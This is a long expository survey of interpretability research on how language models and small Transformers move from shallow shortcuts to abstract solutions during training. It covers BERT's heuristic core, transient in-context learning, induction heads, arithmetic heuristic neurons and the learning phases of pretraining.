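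### A word-overlap shortcut in BERT

*The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) studied BERT after it was fine-tuned, or trained further, to decide whether one sentence implies another. A rule that answers yes whenever the sentences share most of their words is often right on the usual data, but it fails on "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". A test set called HANS contains 1,000 examples of each of several kinds of misleading pair, and the study concentrated on the four kinds that BERT learned to handle best.

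Accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off early in fine-tuning, while accuracy on the traps began to rise much later. Because this delay resembles grokking, Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether competition between sub-networks could explain it. If so, the shortcut and the abstract solution should occupy different parts of the network, and the network's effective size should shrink as the abstract solution takes over, much as it did in the parity networks. Effective size is the size of the smallest sub-network whose accuracy on a chosen set of examples is within three percentage points of the full network's.

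To find sub-networks, the researchers froze the weights and added a switch to each attention head and MLP layer (the block of neurons that follows the attention heads in each layer). Gradient descent adjusted the switches to keep the pruned network's predictions close to the full network's, while a penalty pushed a chosen share of the switches to zero. A pruned head still passed on its average output, so later layers received a typical input. The researchers ran the search with 12 random seeds at each level of pruning, and it never removed an MLP layer.

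At 50% pruning, all 12 sub-networks came within about three points of the full network on ordinary pairs, but they differed widely on the traps. One trap pairs "If the artist slept, the actor ran" with "The actor ran". The sub-networks' accuracy on it ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, and the full network scored 33.0%. The sub-network that scored 50.2% got only 19.5% of the subject-object swaps right. Another got 41.4% of the swaps right but only 18.0% of the "if" sentences. At 70% pruning, virtually every sub-network got almost every trap wrong, yet accuracy on ordinary pairs was still 74% to 76%. An engineer who prunes a model and checks only its in-distribution accuracy could therefore remove most of an abstract solution without noticing.

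Both predictions of the competition account failed. Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in all 24 sub-networks, including those that followed the shortcut almost perfectly. If 12 sub-networks each kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number of heads in all of them would be 144 × 0.3¹², or less than 0.0001. More overlap than chance would produce was expected, since every search tried to reproduce the same network's predictions. But the same nine heads also appeared when the researchers pruned the last checkpoint before BERT began to handle the traps.

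The effective size measured on the traps also rose steeply as accuracy improved, while the size measured on ordinary pairs stayed roughly flat throughout fine-tuning. BERT had kept its early heads and added others. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine shared heads the heuristic core.

### Removing the heuristic core

Four of the nine heads attend mainly between words that occur in both sentences, which is what a word-overlap rule needs. Others attend to the previous word, the next word or the marker that separates the sentences. If the nine heads only carried out the shortcut, removing them should make BERT better at the traps. The table gives accuracy in per cent after removing different heads from the full network.

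| Heads removed | Ordinary pairs | Subject-object swaps | "If" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 33.0 |
| One outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 33.5 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 21.2 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 41.1 |
| Three core heads, in layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 20.1 |

Removing a single head cut accuracy on the swaps from 86.7% to 45.4%, and removing three cut it to 3.6%. That 83.1-point drop is larger than the 75.8 points obtained by removing each of the three heads separately and adding up the drops. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that heads outside the core use its output to compute something more complex. For example, a network has to match each word with its other occurrence before it can detect that "doctor" and "president" have changed places.

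Without the three heads, BERT accepted 96.4% of the false swaps, much as a pure word-overlap rule would. Removing these heads therefore damaged the abstract solution more than the shortcut. Some competition may remain within the core, because removing the head in layer 10 raised accuracy on the "if" sentences by eight points.

The researchers repeated the analysis on a task where BERT had to judge whether two questions had the same meaning. Eight heads appeared in every sub-network, and five of them also belonged to the first core. BERT may therefore have been able to detect repeated words before fine-tuning, though the researchers did not test this. RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design, had a core of 11 heads, and its effective size also rose as it learned to handle the traps. Removing single heads affected RoBERTa less than BERT. The largest effect was a drop in accuracy from 93.2%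 to 73.9% on a trap involving prepositional phrases.

The results for GPT-2 were less clear. Its smallest version was accurate enough to study only on the "if" sentences, where it scored 47.4%. Removing one shared head lowered this to 34.5%, while removing another raised it to 57.6%. Heavier pruning also raised the average accuracy on these sentences, the opposite of the result in BERT. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned shortcuts for rejecting a conclusion as well as for accepting one. They also warn that models with seven billion parameters or more might reach abstract solutions in a different way.

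The overlap between sub-networks would be weak evidence without the removal experiments. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models with two to four billion parameters. When they treated whole heads and MLP layers as the parts, circuits overlapped heavily even for unrelated tasks. By one of their two methods, disabling a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit did. With individual neurons as the parts, the difference was 29.4 points. Two solutions may share a head because it does some general job, or because it does a different job for each.

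In BERT, removing any one core head hardly affected accuracy on ordinary pairs. This is evidence against the core heads doing a general job that every answer needs. A core head could still compute one thing for the shortcut and another for the abstract solution.

### Two grammar rules in one network

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) reports solutions that are closer to true rivals. The researchers trained small Transformers to turn statements into questions. One training statement was "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules work for this statement, but for "my walrus that doesn't wait does move", only the main-clause rule gives a grammatical question.

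At step 15,000, one network got 30% of such test cases right. The researchers then searched for sub-networks by pruning its attention heads in two ways. One search used 100 test examples to find heads that followed the main-clause rule, and produced a sub-network with 100% accuracy on the test cases. The other rewarded wrong answers on those examples and right answers on the training data, and produced a sub-network with 0% accuracy on the test cases and 100% in-distribution accuracy. Pruning could recover the first-auxiliary rule from about step 6,000 and the main-clause rule from about step 9,000, when the full network still scored 5%. Both rules remained recoverable for most of the rest of training, even as the full network moved towards the main-clause rule.

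The contrast with BERT may be partly due to how the two studies searched for sub-networks. Bhaskar and colleagues searched only for sub-networks that matched the full network, whereas this study used examples of the abstract rule. Using these examples makes a hidden solution easier to find, but the search could also assemble one from parts that the network never used together. This risk follows from Orseau and colleagues' theorem.

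The searches are unlikely to have invented the main-clause rule from nothing. The same searches failed on networks with random weights, and the pattern of kept and removed heads (the mask) could store at most 48 bits, one per head, which is far too few to memorise thousands of test answers. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) defends a similar method by arguing that such a mask learns little of the task itself. The trained heads must therefore contain most of what the main-clause rule needs, but they may not have been connected as a working rival before the search. The two sub-networks could also share many heads, as BERT's did.

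The researchers suspect that both rules persisted because the training data never distinguished them. When they added examples that fitted only the main-clause rule, the full network generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps.

### In-context learning that emerges and fades

BERT learned its shortcut first and its abstract solution later. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the more flexible solution came first and then disappeared. They trained a Transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers to label handwritten characters. Each input contained two drawings, each followed by its label, and then a third drawing to be labelled. The third drawing always showed the same character as one of the first two, but was usually drawn by a different person. There were 12,800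 characters with 20 drawings each, and each character kept the same label throughout training.

A network could solve this task by finding the matching drawing and copying the label beside it, which is in-context learning. It could also store each character's label in its weights. Singh and colleagues used four evaluations to distinguish these strategies.

| Evaluation | Change to the input | What a high score indicates |
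|---|---|---|
| In-context | The labels become 0 and 1 | The network reads the pairing from the input |
| In-weights | Neither the right character nor its label appears among the examples | The network recalls the label without help |
| Constrained | The right label appears, but beside a different character | The network knows which of the two labels belongs to the character |
| Flip | The two labels change places | In-context learning outweighs the stored pairing |

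In-context learning appeared early and for a while dominated on the flip evaluation. The two strategies then coexisted between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted towards stored labels. By the end, the network scored close to zero on the flip evaluation and 98.7% on the constrained one, but it almost never produced the right label when that label was absent from the input. Its final strategy was a hybrid that used its weights to choose between the labels in the input. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, shortened here to "stored-label strategy".

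A weighted mixture could describe this shift in the outputs, but not what changed inside the network. During in-context learning, heads in the first layer copy information about each drawing to the position of the label that follows it. At the third drawing, heads in the second layer attend to the label position that holds a matching character and copy its label to the output. Under the stored-label strategy, the first-layer heads at each label position attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe, but could not confirm, that these heads convert the label into a representation of the character it stands for. The second layer can then find the match and copy its label as before.

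They tested this by combining layers from different points in training. When they paired the second layer from the end of training with first layers from earlier checkpoints, the network reproduced the whole sequence, with in-context learning rising and then fading. When they kept the first layer from one checkpoint and paired it with later second layers, the behaviour stopped changing. So after an initial period, almost all of the switch took place in the first layer.

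### Cooperation between competing strategies

The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, a task that only in-context learning can solve. The network got stuck on a long plateau, but one given the second layer from the end of the ordinary run learned quickly. In-context learning therefore emerged more easily when the data also allowed the strategy that would later replace it.

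An earlier period of in-context learning might have made that second layer specially suited to the task. To check, the researchers took second layers from a network trained only on data that required stored labels. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still allowed a new network to learn in context, but earlier and later ones did not. The earlier layers had presumably not developed the matching operation, and the later ones had probably become too specialised.

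The stored-label strategy, by contrast, did not depend on in-context learning, even though in-context learning appeared first in this network. It developed even when the researchers stopped the first-layer heads from attending to the previous position, which disables in-context learning. Once the stored-label strategy had fully formed on suitable data, in-context learning did not emerge, even after the researchers switched to the ordinary training data.

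Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and they reproduced it in a model with four vectors. The vectors **b** and **c** represent the shared second layer. The vector **a** represents the first-layer setting for in-context learning, and **d** the setting for stored labels. Gradient descent minimises

loss = (*E*_context + μ) × *E*_stored + α‖**a**‖²‖**d**‖²

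where *E*_context is the error in the product of **a**, **b** and **c**, and *E*_stored is the error in the product of **d**, **b** and **c**. Each vector gets a useful signal only when the other two in its product are at least partly right, so progress on **b** and **c** helps both strategies. The last term penalises having both first-layer settings at once, and μ is the disadvantage of relying on in-context learning.

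When μ and α are both 0.1, and errors are scaled so that a strategy whose first-layer vector is zero has an error of 1, in-context learning alone gives a loss of 0.1, as do both strategies together. The stored-label strategy alone gives a loss of zero, so training eventually settles on it. But **d** contains 160 numbers and **a** only 20, which makes **d** slower to learn. In the simulations, in-context learning therefore formed first and faded as the model learned **d**. When μ was zero, in-context learning reached zero loss by itself and remained.

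In the real network, in-context learning's disadvantage seems to come from differences between drawings. It has to match two drawings of the same character, whereas the stored-label strategy matches a drawing with a fixed label. When Singh and colleagues made the relevant example identical to the drawing that needed a label, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer Transformer, but that comparison is less complete because in-context learning had only partly faded there under ordinary training. Identical drawings also make the task easier, since a network can match them without recognising the character, so the strategy that persisted may have been a shallower form of in-context learning.

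This reversal depends on the set-up. With 1,600 characters and five drawings of each, in-context learning never emerged. With 12,800 characters, five drawings of each and added MLP layers, it emerged, faded and returned, so it was hard to say which strategy the network would end up using.

### Heads that change jobs in language models

Larger models also appear to reuse parts in this way. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two kinds of attention head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, like the copying circuit in the two-layer network. A function-vector head carries a representation of the task shown in the prompt's examples. To identify function-vector heads, the researchers took each head's average output on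 prompts for a task and inserted it into a prompt with shuffled example answers. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more likely.

In seven models with public training checkpoints, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

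They offer two explanations. Induction may be a simpler mechanism from which the network develops the more abstract one. Or a head may keep doing induction while taking on other functions, which would lower its induction score. If the second explanation were right, pure function-vector heads should matter less, but removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still damaged in-context learning considerably. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

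Researchers would have to block induction during training to test whether it is a necessary step, and Yin and Steinhardt leave that to future work. In the two-layer network, in-context learning came before the stored-label strategy but wasn't needed for it, so the order in which strategies appear doesn't show that one depends on another.

Removing the remaining induction heads from finished models had little effect. In models with more than a billion parameters, it reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples about as much as removing random heads did, as long as the researchers kept the strongest function-vector heads. In BERT, by contrast, the early heads were still essential at the end of training.

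### Replacing, extending and rewiring

Gwern's account describes an abstract sub-model overtaking shallow ones, which suggests that each sub-model is a complete solution whose influence rises or falls. At least two other changes could produce the same improvement in accuracy. After training, removing the parts that the network learned early helps to distinguish these possibilities.

| What happens inside | Effect of removing the early parts | Closest example |
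|---|---|---|
| A separate solution takes over | The abstract solution still works | Three-bit parity |
| New parts build on old ones | The abstract solution fails | The heuristic core in BERT |
| The same parts change their job | No separate early part is left to remove | Induction heads that become function-vector heads |

If the abstract solution uses the shortcut's features, deleting them can leave the network less robust, as it did in BERT. Changing how later layers use those features would be safer. Shared features may also be one reason retraining only the last layer helped BERT less than it helped the bird classifiers, whose response to a whole image was nearly the sum of their responses to the bird and the background. Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment did not test that explanation.

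Sub-networks that share parts also fit the idea of an ensemble poorly. When an ensemble averages its members' answers, removing one member leaves the others' answers unchanged. But removing a core head from BERT changes the inputs to the heads that depend on it, and so changes what they compute. Shifting weight from one fixed sub-model to another cannot describe this, because one sub-model is part of the other.

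### Arithmetic from many small rules

In arithmetic, a capable solution may consist almost entirely of simple rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one step. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of its performance. The researchers classified 91% of these neurons as heuristics, meaning each responds to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range.

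No such rule can answer the question alone, but several together can. Suppose some neurons favour answers from 150 to 180, others favour answers ending in 8, and others favour answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third. The frequencies in the modular addition circuit combine in a similar way.

When the researchers disabled all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the prompts that heuristic applied to fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%. Other heuristics partly made up for the loss. Prompts the model got wrong had slightly more applicable heuristic neurons than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer less total support.

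Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table. Later studies have found more organisation than this description suggests. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate groups of neurons that produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer in parallel. *Close enough?* (2026) describes evidence that errors in long additions are often off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary, which is the kind of mistake an imprecise procedure would make.

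Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for several tasks. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 into February. The researchers showed this by copying part of the model's internal activity from the month question into an ordinary sum, which made the model answer 14. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 contribute to the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They fall into clusters, each tracking the sum on a cycle of a particular length, such as 2, 5 or 10.

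The model also represents sums on cycles of 20, 50 and 100. All these lengths divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each cycle, and the copied activity often made 114 more likely as well. When the model named the wrong month, the same method recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

A model can also use the same neurons to solve problems written in different formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested three Llama models on arithmetic problems written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. The smallest model got 21.0% of multiplications right in symbols but 73.3% in code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful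 run to the failed one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues infer that the formats use one circuit in different states. But the copied activity may already contain the answer, so the correction does not prove that the circuit could have computed it from the failed prompt. The shared neurons also did not always do the same job, since on average only 31% of them received exactly the same classification in all three formats.

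Nikankin and colleagues looked for signs of overtaking in the training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, another of their four models. The model gradually acquired its final set of heuristic neurons between step 23,000, when they first found good arithmetic performance, and the end of training at step 143,000. Neurons in that final set already accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution, on average, at each checkpoint. At every stage, disabling 25 relevant heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, which makes it unlikely that the heuristics replaced a separate, earlier mechanism. The analysis could still have missed a rival that appeared and disappeared before step 23,000, while the model was poor at arithmetic.

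## What language models learn first during pretraining

The small networks that grok train repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, uses so much text that most passages appear about once. GPT-3 completed only about half a pass over its data, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Nearly every step brings new examples, so the number of distinct examples grows with the number of training steps, and memorizing past answers helps only where the text repeats. If shallow solutions still come first in pretraining, repeated examples can't be the reason.

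### Falling error in bits per character

Gwern illustrates the order of learning by sketching how a model's loss on English text might fall. A byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing gives a loss of log₂ 256 = 8 bits per character.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned, in Gwern's sketch |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, and how to punctuate |
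| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to begin to make sense |
| 1–2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |

Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argues that the last small gains require the most reasoning. In one 73-character example sentence, the correct pronoun is "she" rather than "he" because the person is named "Janelle". Guessing between the two adds 1 bit of loss, so a model that learns the rule lowers its loss on that sentence by 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character, and gains nothing on sentences without such a pronoun.

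These figures are an illustration, and measurements fit them only loosely. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) calculates comparable figures for the Pile, the text collection used to train the open Pythia models. Predicting tokens only from how often each one occurs gives a loss of 2.89 bits per byte, where a byte is one character in ordinary English text. Taking the previous token into account lowers the loss to 2.04. A model could therefore reach the level at which Gwern's sentences begin to make sense by using only the previous token.

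Part of the difference comes from the tokens, which supply most of the spelling before training begins, so a model trained on them mostly skips the first stages of Gwern's sketch. The Pile also contains more than English prose. But Gwern's essay quotes a 1996 result of 1.46 bits per character from an *n*-gram model, which predicts each item from the *n* − 1 items before it. That is well below the 2 bits at which such models start to fall behind in Gwern's sketch. A loss figure alone doesn't identify the rule that produced it, so researchers need tests on which the candidate rules give different results.

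### Simple statistics before complex ones

One such test replaces the training data with simplified copies. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) made three copies of the CIFAR-10 photographs. In the crudest, the images of each class matched the real images of that class in the average value of every pixel and in the covariances (how pairs of pixels vary together), but were otherwise random. The other two copies came from image generators, one better than the other.

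The researchers trained the same classifier on each copy and on the real photographs, starting from the same weights, and tested every version on real photographs. For about 50 steps, the classifier trained on the crudest copy was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs, so the structure missing from that copy made no visible difference to accuracy during those steps. The classifiers trained on the better copies matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

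Belrose and colleagues reversed the design by training classifiers on real images and testing them on altered ones. The researchers edited images of one class until their averages and covariances matched those of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one classifier assigned more than 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% expected by chance. Later in training, the classifiers became much less sensitive to such edits.

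Belrose and colleagues suggest why low-order statistics might come first. For a single input number *x* with mean μ, the average loss expands as

average loss = *L*(μ) + *L*″(μ)/2 × E[(*x* − μ)²] + *L*‴(μ)/6 × E[(*x* − μ)³] + …

where E means the average over the data. The divisors grow quickly (2, 6, 24, 120), so if the derivatives of *L* are of similar size before training, the mean and variance account for most of the loss. Training later enlarges the other terms. This is a plausibility argument and not a proof, since nothing guarantees that the derivatives start out similar.

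The same idea applies to text. Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer sequences correspond exactly to averages, covariances and higher-order statistics. They then used the frequencies of tokens and token pairs in the Pile to generate two kinds of artificial text. In one, they drew each token independently according to how common it is. In the other, they drew each token based only on the one before it. They measured the loss of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on both kinds throughout training.

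The loss on both kinds of artificial text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The low point came earlier on the single-token text. At that stage, the models were predicting much as frequency tables would, so their loss was low on text with no other structure. The loss probably rose because the models then learned to predict structure that the artificial text lacked.

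The second fall seems to have a different cause. Late in training, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss was lower at later positions in each artificial sequence. The model was apparently inferring the sequence's statistics from earlier tokens, which is a form of in-context learning. Belrose and colleagues' evidence for this explanation is correlational, because they compared timing and did not disable the mechanism.

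### From single tokens to longer sequences

The early stages of training are easy to recognise from a model's sample outputs. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with different starting weights and a different order of text each time. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models generally produced coherent sentences, such as "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

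The researchers also compared the models' predictions with those of *n*-gram models. The predictions came closest to single-token frequencies at around step 1,000, and then to the frequencies of sequences of two, three, four and five tokens, in that order. By step 1,000, each model had been trained on about 33 million tokens, less than 1% of its 5.1-billion-token dataset, so the first stage ended long before any text repeated.

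In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found the same order in 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Some were Transformers, and others used Mamba or RWKV, which process text without standard attention. When the researchers trained all three architectures on the same text, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards. The order therefore seems to come more from the prediction task than from the details of the Transformer, although the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained only briefly.

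They then tried to predict the probability each model gave a word, using three simple quantities: the word's frequency, its five-word *n*-gram probability, and how similar its meaning was to that of the words before it. At the peak, these quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation. After roughly the first hundred steps, the quantities always explained at least half, even in the largest model.

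This doesn't mean that half of a finished model's computation consists of word counts, because a model with no *n*-gram circuit would still agree with the counts much of the time. After "the United States of", for example, a five-word count and a thorough understanding of the sentence both predict "America". The decline in fit is more informative, because it was largest in the largest models and occurred as they began to beat smaller ones on standard benchmarks.

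The study also provides limited evidence on whether the number of steps or the number of distinct examples determines when models reach each stage. Pythia models were trained on about 2 million tokens per step, and the models trained on another collection, OpenWebText, on about half a million. If the number of tokens determined the timing, Pythia models should need about a quarter as many steps. Instead, the OpenWebText models generally reached each stage in fewer steps. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

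In Gwern's account, the sub-models that lead early either memorise pieces of the data or use superficial features. These experiments support the part about superficial features, because the early rules are general statistics of the language that work on new text from the start. Later rules use more context. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 single-token frequencies but 2.5 billion possible pairs, so the later statistics take longer to describe as well as longer to learn.

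### Abrupt changes under a smooth loss

The total loss usually falls smoothly throughout, which can hide sudden changes in its parts. Suppose a text contains 1,000 equally common groups of tokens, and the loss on each group drops from 6 bits to 2 in a single step. Each drop lowers the average by 4/1,000 = 0.004 bits. If the drops come 100 steps apart, the average falls from 6 to 2 over 100,000 steps in what looks like a straight line. If 100 groups dropped together, the average would fall by 0.4 bits at once, which would be easy to see.

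Chang and colleagues observed this for individual tokens. They tracked the loss on each of a million tokens of unseen text and found many sudden falls and rises. Among 269 tokens that the models ended up predicting very well after large setbacks, 92% had a sudden increase in loss of more than 2.5 bits that later disappeared. The timing was consistent between runs. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were.

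Each of the five runs went through the text in a different order, so the examples in a particular batch can't explain a jump that recurs in all of them. Chang and colleagues conclude that some things become learnable only once the model has reached a certain state. One unstable case was the "lane" at the end of a passage that describes an app tool called fastlane and ends "so fastlane". "Fast" is seldom followed by "lane" in ordinary text, but a model that can copy from earlier in the passage would predict it easily.

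Induction heads provide that kind of copying, and their formation has a large enough effect to be visible in the total loss. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 Transformers during training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. It measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, which becomes more negative as a model makes better use of earlier text. Most of the improvement came in a short period early in training, when induction heads formed and the loss curve showed a bump.

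The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers, as did the copying circuit in the network that labelled drawings. One-layer models can't form it and had no such bump. The copying rule is very short, but it is more abstract than a table of common pairs because it works for any pair of tokens, including random ones.

Timing alone is weak evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, because anything else that developed at the same time could explain it equally well. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to alter when induction heads could form, and the improvement shifted with them. Disabling the heads in small trained models also removed much of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues describe their case as preliminary.

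Yin and Steinhardt's ablations make the broadest version of the earlier study's claim less likely, because larger models relied mainly on function-vector heads to learn tasks from examples. But the two studies measured different things. A model can use induction heads to predict repeated names late in a passage and other heads to learn a task from its prompt.

The bump could come from saddle-to-saddle dynamics or from the kind of combined gradual changes in many heads that *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes.

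### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found another abrupt change and tested its role by interfering with training. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and some of its attention heads come to focus on words that are grammatically linked, a pattern the researchers call syntactic attention structure. When BERT fills in "nests" in "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may attend to the verb and another to the adjective.

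BERT's attention between grammatically linked words appeared suddenly, during a steep drop in the loss at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Slightly later in the same drop, BERT became much better at BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. To find out whether this improvement depended on the attention pattern, Chen and colleagues added a loss term that penalised or rewarded the pattern. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

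| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising it throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. This is stronger evidence than ablating a finished model, because the network had all of training to develop an alternative. It developed a partial one, since 67% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing.

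Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training helped early and hurt later, which suggests that it competes with something else the network needs. When the researchers penalized syntactic attention instead, the model improved in a different way at about step 6,000. They think this alternative uses words from the whole passage, regardless of how near they are. When they removed the penalty after that point, syntactic attention did not appear in its usual sudden form. Removing the penalty during the transition produced the worst models.

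The small benefit of brief suppression deserves less weight, because the researchers chose 3,000 steps for having the lowest test loss of the settings they tried, and the advantage over ordinary training was no longer significant when they trained for longer. Even so, the experiment suggests that learning does not always move simply from shallow solutions to abstract ones. Attention to grammar is far more abstract than counting word pairs, yet here it behaved like an easy early solution that could hinder the learning of a useful alternative.

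### Late hierarchical generalisation

Some small Transformers learn grammatical structure very late in training. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty et al., 2023) trained networks with 2 to 10 layers on three tasks, using ten random starts for each depth. One task was the question task from *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, in which the hierarchical rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb. The other two were choosing verb forms and closing nested brackets of 20 types.

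Accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off early, and earlier studies stopped training at that point. Average accuracy on examples that require the hierarchical rule was then still below 40% for questions and below 50% for verbs. After 300,000 steps, it had risen to almost 90% for questions and almost 80% for verbs. Networks of medium depth succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones mostly failed. The weights shrank in modular addition, but here the parameter norm grew in every network, so shrinking weights do not explain why the rule took over.

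This delay is poor evidence about pretraining. The networks trained repeatedly on the same 100,000 sentences for each task, questions and verbs, and both the hierarchical rule and the simpler one fitted every sentence. Ordinary text contains many sentences that only the hierarchical rule fits, and adding such examples to the question task removed the long delay. BERT's grammar also improved suddenly early in its training, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which similar models learn syntax before world knowledge and reasoning.

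Models may learn hierarchy through the same progression that leads them to longer *n*-grams. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generated sequences from branching trees and controlled the maximum distance at which two items could be correlated. During training, Transformers learned correlations over increasing distances, one level of the tree at a time. By the end, they came close to the exact procedure for inferring the missing parts of a tree. A network that starts by learning correlations between neighbouring items can therefore arrive at a hierarchical rule without adopting an unrelated rule along the way.

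### What happens to the early rules

An early rule might disappear, survive for the cases it handles well, or become part of a later mechanism. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a rule that disappeared in a small network trained to copy the right label from its input. Before it formed induction heads, the network had learned only that the answer was one of the two labels in its input, and it chose between them at random. Guessing between two labels instead of all five possible labels cuts the loss from log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits to 1 bit. At this stage, first-layer heads contributed directly to the output. By the end of training, cutting that direct connection lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

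Language models seem to keep more of what they learn early. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched Pythia and GPT-2 models for sub-networks that predict the next token from the current one alone. They froze the weights and trained a mask to keep some and set the rest to zero. About 10 million parameters were enough, whatever the model's size. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, a sub-network with 0.17% of the parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) made predictions that correlated at 0.96 with the true statistics of token pairs, compared with 0.63 for the full model.

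These sub-networks lasted throughout pretraining. They matched pair statistics best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had been closest to those statistics. The model's representation of pair statistics was therefore still improving after its predictions had begun to diverge from them. After step 4,000, the information became more spread out. A sub-network of 500,000 parameters could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training.

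A mask over so many parameters can store a lot of information by itself, and the search also found somewhat less accurate pair predictors in untrained networks. The ablations are therefore stronger evidence than the sub-networks' existence. When Chang and Bergen removed the pair sub-network from a finished model, the model repeated a single frequent token over and over. Removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters from the same layers had almost no effect.

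Most of each sub-network lies in the first MLP layer, which converts a representation of the current token into something closer to a prediction of the next. Later layers build on this result. Similarly, the better rule in BERT depended on the heuristic core. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reuses the parameters for token pairs to make subtler predictions, which would explain why information about the pairs becomes harder to extract.

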